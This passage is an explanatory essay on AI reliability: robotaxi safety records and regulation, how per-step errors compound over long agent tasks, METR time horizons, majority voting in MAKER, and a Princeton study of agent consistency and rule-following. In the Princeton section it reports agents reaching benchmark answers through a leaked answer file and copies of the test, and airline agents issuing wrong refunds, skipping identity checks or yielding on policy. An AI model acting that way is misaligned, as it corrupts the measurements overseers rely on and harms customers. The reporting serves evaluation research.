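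The definition of failure matters as much as the unit. In all these figures, a trip counts as a success if nobody gets hurt, even if the car ran a red light. The figures also depend on other drivers. Rear-end collisions make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. Waymo's data don't show which vehicle was in front, but a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind. Improving the car may therefore be unable to eliminate part of the remaining error rate.

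### Failures that hurt nobody

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It says the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

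Waymo had already tried to fix this. It began freeway service in California in November 2025, paused it in May after similar incidents, recalled its cars in June and resumed the service in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). According to the June recall report, Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

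Waymo had other, similar failures. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

In September, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October, it began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). Neither step is a finding against the company.

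The harmless incidents don't raise crash rates. The freeway incidents would hardly affect the comparison anyway, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets. A car can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do and still fail at something almost any licensed driver can do, such as noticing that a road is closed.

### Remote help and chosen streets

A Waymo car in an unusual situation can contact a person, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Karpathy told Patel that companies had not really removed the driver: "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo says an outside audit found its cars autonomous by the industry's standards.

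Tesla's remote staff can also take control of the car, and the company includes crashes that happen while they do in its safety figures. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's blog post, counts five crash reports in which remote operators had intervened. Remote operators can therefore fail too, though the count doesn't show whether they caused the crashes or were trying to prevent them.

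Companies also choose where their cars go. Waymo's five areas get no appreciable snow, and Tesla keeps its robotaxis off highways. Like handing over difficult invoices, these restrictions lower the reliability the car itself must reach without making the service less reliable for passengers.

The comparison with people is reasonable for judging whether a passenger or a pedestrian on a street in Phoenix is safer with a Waymo car than with a human driver, because the benchmark comes from the same area and the remote staff are part of the service. It doesn't show whether the car drives as well as a person, because the figures measure the car, its remote staff and the choice of streets together. People also drive in blizzards and on roads they have never seen, with nobody to call. To separate the car's ability from the other factors, researchers would need to know how often the cars request remote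 help and what would have happened without it.

The threshold argument depends on the first comparison, because a city decides whether to allow a whole service. Anyone who uses Waymo's record to show that machines have reached human *skill* at driving needs the second comparison.

### Why it took so long

One explanation for the delay is that human drivers are hard to match. Suppose the early demonstrations worked on 90% of trips, or one nine. Human drivers reach 4.5 nines per trip if only injury crashes count as failures, so the cars had 3.5 nines left to gain. Karpathy recalls each nine taking 1.7 to 2.5 years, which puts the total at six to nine years. Counting from his ride in 2014, the cars would have matched human drivers between 2020 and 2023, the same period in which Waymo opened in its first three cities.

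This fits almost too well, given that Karpathy's pace describes Tesla, not Waymo. When a demonstration fails, a safety driver usually takes the wheel and no one gets hurt, so the cars may have started with more than one nine of reliability at avoiding injuries. The calculation shows that a high bar *could* explain a delay this long without any special weakness in the technology.

Cars that people can buy provide better evidence. Driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise steer and brake but need a human driver who stays alert. IIHS describes them as widely available, while cars that drive themselves without supervision operate only in limited conditions. As the threshold argument predicts, a system that isn't reliable enough to drive alone can still sell well if a person is there to correct its mistakes. But people supervise badly. IIHS warns that watching a car drive is monotonous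 and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

A second explanation is that the cars lacked skill in rare situations. Their failures in construction zones support this, particularly because the problem returned after a recall meant to fix it. This explanation overlaps with the first, because failures at closed lanes would hardly matter if succeeding on 99% of trips were enough.

Comparing cars and people in the same situation can tell these two explanations apart. If both entered closed work zones equally often, the cars would have no special weakness there, and only the strictness of the standard would be holding them back. If cars entered them a hundred times as often while crashing less overall, their skill would be uneven in the ordinary sense. Regulators' files record the failures but not how many work zones the cars passed correctly, so this rate is unknown. Still, when three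 cars enter the same closure on one day, a gap in the software's abilities seems more likely than bad luck.

The third explanation is that cost, law and mapping held the cars back. Karpathy thought in 2025 that Waymo had so few cars because they weren't economical, and the empty miles suggest that this is still a problem. The law also restricts Tesla, which leaves the San Francisco Bay Area out of its driverless mileage because it must keep a safety driver in the car there (TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026)). But Waymo gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September under the same rules. According to EVXL, Waymo had documented more than 13 million test miles there before it got its commercial driverless permit, while Tesla had logged 562 miles since 2016. For Tesla, the legal obstacle is largely the requirement to provide evidence of reliability.

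Mapping looks like a smaller obstacle than it once did. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Cost and logistics probably explain why the service took years to spread after 2020 better than they explain why it didn't begin until then. The high bar and the rare situations better explain the earlier delay, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

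### Whether machines face a stricter standard

California's freeway ban looks like a double standard. On surface streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, and nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents. The state also lets people drive on its freeways even though some of them drive into work zones.

The state does punish individual drivers, though, and a person who kept driving into closed lanes after a warning might well lose their licence. Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one is likely to affect thousands. The ban also leaves the cars on ordinary streets, where their record is good, and ends when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. That seems closer to how a state treats a dangerous driver than to a demand for perfection.

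Reporting rules give clearer evidence of unequal treatment. Until 2025, a robotaxi company had to file a report if a car scraped its underside entering a parking lot, while human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes. News coverage is also unequal. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* describes the headlines after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Accidents of this kind seldom become national news when a person is driving.

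Some authorities have been less strict. Tesla could carry paying passengers in Austin while its cars were crashing several times as often as human drivers, although those early rides had safety monitors. Rules differ too much between states to all be the result of a single public demand for superhuman machines.

A stricter standard can also lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared, in a model, introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people with waiting until they are much safer, and found that introducing them early prevented more harm. The same reasoning applies to the freeway ban, because some passengers will now travel with human drivers instead. Whether that is more dangerous depends on how often Waymo's cars crash on freeways, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

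## How small error rates add up over long tasks

By the estimates above, a Waymo car is about 9.4 nines reliable per decision but only 5.3 nines per trip, because a trip involves thousands of decisions and a single bad one can injure somebody. Long office jobs, such as building software or closing a company's monthly accounts, also take many steps. If a mistake at any step spoils the result, an AI agent with an excellent success rate per step can still have a poor one for the whole job.

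### From steps to tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then p multiplied by itself n times, or

p^n.

The system completes a task half the time when p^n = 0.5, which happens at n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
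|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Each extra nine of per-step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, allows a task ten times as long at the same success rate. A 100-step task therefore needs about 99.99% accuracy per step to succeed 99% of the time. A tenfold increase in either the task's length or the loss from an error adds about one nine to the accuracy each step requires.

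An AI system may therefore look weak at long jobs even when a mistake does no more harm there than in a short one. Writing a slogan takes one step and closing the accounts may take hundreds, so length could explain part of the contrast between them. But length matters only when an error in one step affects later ones. A system that writes 1,000 separate product descriptions at 99% accuracy produces about 990 good ones, but it would almost never complete a task of 1,000 dependent steps at the same accuracy per step.

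### Small gains per step, large gains per task

If a model's accuracy on each step improves from 99% to 99.9%, it can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one point, so a reader who sees only that score might conclude that progress has nearly stopped.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues studied whether language models can carry out a long task when they already have the correct plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found models fail at many-step tasks even with the plan, but that small improvements per step could lead to exponential improvements in the length of task a model can complete.

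Similar arithmetic came up in an earlier dispute about whether larger language models acquire some abilities suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth gains look sudden. For example, if a ten-digit answer to a sum counts only when every digit is right, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60% as the success rate per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. Giving credit for each correct digit would show a steady climb. But for someone who needs the whole number, the jump in usefulness is real, even if the underlying skill rose smoothly.

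### Time horizons and half-lives

The best-known measurements of AI on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve of success against length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours.

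In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

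The model also predicts that the horizon at any other success rate q is h × ln q / ln 0.5. The last column applies this formula to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate | Horizon as a multiple of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 52 seconds |

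An agent that can often do work that takes a person a day meets the reliability standards of accounting or driving only on tasks that take a person about a minute.

Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found that it came close to matching the performance of real models. This slightly weakens Ord's explanation, because many of those puzzles depend on one correct insight rather than a long chain of steps, and a curve that fits both kinds of task can't show that chains cause the failures.

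### Why 80% horizons are shorter than predicted

The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one. In practice the gap is wider. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% ones. The table gives three examples, all Anthropic models.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
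|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 19% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from METR's older set of tasks. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes second-hand from Blockchain News, so it deserves less weight than the others.

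Differences between tasks can explain the wider gap. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes half of all three-hour tasks, approximately, so the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of about 58 minutes. The actual horizon is 40 minutes, because the agent starts failing the hard tasks early, which lowers its average success rate below 80%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

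METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 are good evidence that tasks do differ this much. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for it, six attempts would give the same result every time on only about 3% to 7% of these tasks, instead of about two thirds.

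A 50% success rate can describe an agent that is dependable on some tasks and hopeless on others. A company that could tell these tasks apart in advance might hand over the third that the agent does dependably, just as the accounts department could hand over its easy invoices. But six successes in a row would not prove that the agent is dependable on a task, because an agent that fails one time in five still has a 26% chance of such a run.

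### What METR can't measure

METR (2026) set out the limits of its method in a January note by one of the original paper's main authors. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement, because METR's curve has only two parameters. An agent that improves on very hard tasks can change the curve's slope and so get a lower 80% horizon.

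Very long tasks are scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 were eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Results for recent models also depend on statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and some 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

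Time horizons at high success rates are even harder to measure. METR says that to measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. If 2% were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to time people on them.

Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires extrapolation, and the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives about four minutes, while a METR-style curve drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons gives about seven seconds. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and finds that one gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other's. He calls these horizons "deeply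 uncertain" and adds that much useful work needs 99% reliability.

### Fast horizons and slow nines

Horizons have grown quickly, but reliability can still gain nines slowly. In the half-life model, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate for a given amount of work, so each additional nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings.

METR's original paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, gaining a nine of reliability takes 23 months, and Ord puts it at about two years. Both figures fall within the range of 1.7 to 2.5 years implied by Karpathy's memory of Tesla, so the two accounts agree better than they first appear to. Progress then sped up. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, or doubled every three and a half months. If a horizon doubles every four months, the model gains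 a nine in about 13 months.

Even at that pace, agents would take a long time to become reliable enough for jobs that tolerate few errors. To complete one-hour tasks 99.9% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 693 hours, or a little over four months of full-time work. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double 5.4 times, which would take about 22 months if each doubling takes four months, or 38 months if each takes seven. These estimates don't show how much work each additional nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) takes.

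The 13-month figure assumes, among other things, that a longer horizon means fewer errors on all tasks. GPT-5's results suggest that horizons can also grow when a new model learns to solve tasks that the old one always failed but makes just as many errors on the easy ones. This would raise its 50% horizon but not its 99% horizon. Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.5, which Ord describes as having a great 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

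Another assumption is that the trend at a 50% success rate also holds at 99%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* provides some support, finding doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. METR expects similar trends at higher success rates, but nobody has measured the trend above 80%, which is less than one nine (90%).

The calculation also assumes that the doubling continues and that METR's tasks resemble real work. Those tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR says horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If those horizons also double every four months, they are about two years behind the horizons for METR's main tasks.

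### Whether one error leads to another

The formula p^n assumes that the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on what happened in earlier steps. In practice, one error might make later ones more likely, or an agent might notice and fix its mistakes.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine language models on artificial tasks with up to 32 dependent steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, p^n, which assumes the same accuracy p at each of n steps, described the decline in performance better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the failure rate rises as a run goes on.

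The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model makes mistakes more often as the task goes on. In the account task, one wrong balance can make later balances wrong even if the model does every later sum correctly. A model that made new mistakes at a constant rate of 5% per step and never corrected them would average 76% accuracy over the first ten of thirty steps and 27% over the last ten.

Another task in the same study provides more persuasive evidence. The model had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded every time with four links and 87% of the time with eight. If its failure rate per link had then stayed constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Most models in the study are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may not show drops of the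 same size.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) also reports that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but eight of the ten open models it tested did better on long tasks than it predicted, and two did worse. The 396 tasks ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. The paper predicts a model's success rate on long tasks, those of 30 minutes to two hours, by raising the model's success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 93% of short tasks, which predicts 75% of long ones, and it completed 85%. The long tasks took people at least six times as long as the short ones, so a constant failure rate would predict even lower success than the fourth power does.

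The kind of work mattered more than its length. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing score fell from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The time a task takes a person is therefore a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to fail.

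Agents can complete longer tasks if they fix their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of them before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good. This raises its reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%, so it can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, even though it makes just as many mistakes at first. Newer agents seem better at this. When METR's researchers read about 60 transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they noticed that later models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while an early version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. This is an impression from a small sample, and it doesn't show what share of mistakes the agents fixed.

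People may also be better than AI agents at correcting their earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would mean about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that better error correction could explain this, though he also notes that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern.

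In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, and for every model it implied a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why such a curve can't establish whether the failure rate falls within individual tasks. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, every task has a constant failure rate. But almost all the successes at long task lengths come from the easy tasks, so the overall curve flattens as if agents became less likely to fail as they went on. Zhao proves that the same curve could even come from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

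Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. From these attempts, Zhao finds no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model, and some evidence of a rising one for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, that evidence disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks on which METR timed people. A rising rate could also just mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The method relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, so it remains unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go. The formula p^n is still useful for seeing how much an extra nine of reliability helps, but it poorly predicts success on a long task from success on short ones.

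### A million steps without an error

If errors are independent, they can be removed without a better model. Meyerson and colleagues demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, leading models had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

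Their system, MAKER, breaks the puzzle into single moves. For each move, it gives a language model the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asks for the next move and the resulting position. It repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these tend to come from confused reasoning.

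If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of finishing if 99% of answers are right | Chance of finishing if 99.9% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|
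| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead adds about as many nines of reliability as the model started with. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model with an error rate on the order of one in a thousand. With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly.

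The expected cost is roughly

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one answer, s the number of steps, and v the share of answers that pass the filter. The term 2p − 1 reflects how fast the right answer pulls ahead. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the cost comes to about three answers per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success, that model needs a lead of two votes on a task of 1,000 steps and three on a task of a million.

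However, the system has to vote after every step. If a model with per-step accuracy p took m steps between votes, the cost would be about 1/p^(m−1) times as high, because two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly. At 99% accuracy per step, voting only once every 1,000 steps would cost about 23,000 times as much.

Voting is close to the cheap, general method of adding nines that would undermine the claim that reliability improves slowly, but it works only under certain conditions. First, the model must not keep making the same mistake. Suppose that on one step in a million the model prefers a wrong answer. More votes then make the error more certain, and the chance of completing a million steps can't exceed 37%, however large a lead the winning answer must have. Meyerson and colleagues had checked 10,000 random steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. Even so,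 one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, and without the strict filter many more steps had two wrong answers in a row than chance would predict. Voting can't correct shared errors, which can be far more common on less uniform problems, as they were among the three copies of Claude in Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi test.

The other condition is that somebody can split the task. The Towers of Hanoi has a known strategy, which Meyerson and colleagues put in every prompt. Each move has one right answer, which depends only on the current position and the last move. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out instructions rather than come up with a plan. They report promising early results with a version of their method that splits problems up by itself, but only on multiplying large numbers.

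Many long jobs can't be divided like this. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a long task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that sees only one step at a time would lack that memory.

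## Reliability measured separately from accuracy

When METR gave GPT-5 six attempts at each task, the model always completed some tasks and always failed others of about the same length. An average success rate doesn't show this pattern, which can determine whether a company can use an agent.

### Fixed failures and random failures

Suppose two agents each pay 90% of 10,000 invoices correctly. The first gets all 1,000 foreign invoices wrong and every domestic one right, while the second gets a random 1,000 wrong. As before, a clerk charges $4 per invoice and a wrong payment costs $2,000.

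With the first agent, the company can give the 1,000 foreign invoices to the clerk, which costs $4,000 and leaves no wrong payments. The second agent gets 10% of every batch wrong, so the clerk has to pay all 10,000 invoices, which costs $40,000.

Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in at least one of k attempts. The second, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

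pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

| Attempts (k) | Fixed failures: pass@k and pass^k | Random failures: pass@k | Random failures: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | practically 100% | 35% |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is the relevant measure for a copywriter who needs one good slogan. An airline that has to give ten customers the same correct answer needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and its failures are independent, it would answer all ten customers correctly only about 35% of the time.

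However, voting removes most random failures. If each agent attempts every payment five times and the majority answer is used, the second agent's accuracy rises to at least 99.1%, while the first agent's stays at 90%. A company that knows only that an agent is 90% accurate can't tell whether to repeat the work, which helps with random failures, or hand over part of it, which helps with fixed ones.

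### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, used two sets of tasks to measure these differences in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People usually get over 90% of them right. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

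Their twelve metrics cover the four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar time and money | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Simulated timeouts and server errors, renamed fields, five rewordings of each task |
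| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure, the Brier score | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the records of each run |

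An overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The final version of the study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, differs from the preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team added newer models and closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers. These included a file of the answers and websites that hosted copies of the test. The team also fixed faults in its own software, one of which had made the agent fail every task with a spreadsheet. Those failures would otherwise have looked like a consistent weakness of the models.

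### How consistent the agents were

Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all or none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four or one, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two. The preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made its consistency scores too low. The final version replaces those scores.

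The corrected scores for the 15 agents, averaged over both sets of tasks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. Under the formula, a score of 0.87 means that an agent had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 means mixed results on between 47% and 70%.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. Those figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks better than the planned five, with 62 successes in 78 attempts and mixed results on five tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, and 23 or 24 at least once.

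| | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| If all its failures were fixed | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| If every task were equally uncertain | 99% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, worked out from its scores | 88% or 92% | 69% or 73% |

GPT-5.5 therefore fell between the two imaginary agents. An airline could rely on it for about seven in ten of these tasks, if it knew which ones.

Agents were less consistent on GAIA's open-ended questions. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, one agent had an accuracy of 74.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.64. By the same kind of arithmetic, the share of questions it answered correctly every time was only 30% to 60%.

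Even successful runs differed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the time and money they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

### Rewording and technical faults

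Rewording instructions reduced agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. Across Princeton's 15 agents, accuracy averaged 97% of its normal level under simulated faults, 95% with changed data formats and 86% with reworded instructions. The rewordings imitated how people type, with abbreviations, typos and remarks such as "latest census pls", and were supposed to keep every detail of the original.

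Wording mattered more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where rewording requests did not lower GPT-5.5's accuracy. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few tools to choose from, while an agent that misreads a research question may start the wrong search and build on its results.

The comparison partly reflects how mild the faults were. The test software injected a fault into 20% of calls to outside tools, but in the published pseudocode it retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The rewording, by contrast, affected every task. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and an automatic filter removed only stray formatting and very short versions, so some agents may have failed because the rewording left out a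 detail.

The finding still matters to anyone who tests an agent with neatly written requests and then opens it to the public. It doesn't show that agents handle serious technical problems well.

### Confidence that carries little information

Good calibration isn't enough for deciding which cases to hand to a person. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures.

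Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Princeton's 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80% of the time, scored 0.54.

Calibration has improved much in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that setting aside low-confidence tasks raised accuracy noticeably for only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

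For these results, the researchers measured confidence by asking the agent, because people who use commercial models can't inspect the models' internal signals. A second model could judge the work instead, or a developer could train a separate program to predict failures. A company could also run the agent several times and treat disagreement as a warning. That would catch many random failures, but none that happen the same way every time.

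An AI system's mistake can be expensive when its answer gives no sign of uncertainty. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, when the airline's policy did not allow it. He bought a full-fare ticket to travel to a funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues think tests like theirs would have revealed such failures before release. That is plausible, but they did not test Air Canada's chatbot.

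### Wrong charges and refunds

The safety tests on τ-bench checked whether agents changed bookings without permission, used the wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation among all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but Princeton's results page is less reassuring. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. Nine of the 15 agents had an average weight above 0.5, so each must have had at least one high-severity violation. GPT-5.5 complied in about 94% of its τ-bench runs, but its violations had an average weight of 0.6.

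GPT-4o made these judgements and can be wrong too, and they cover only a small number of violations. Even so, a combined score can mislead. GPT-5.5's score of 0.96 sounds excellent, but its typical violation was worse than medium.

### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

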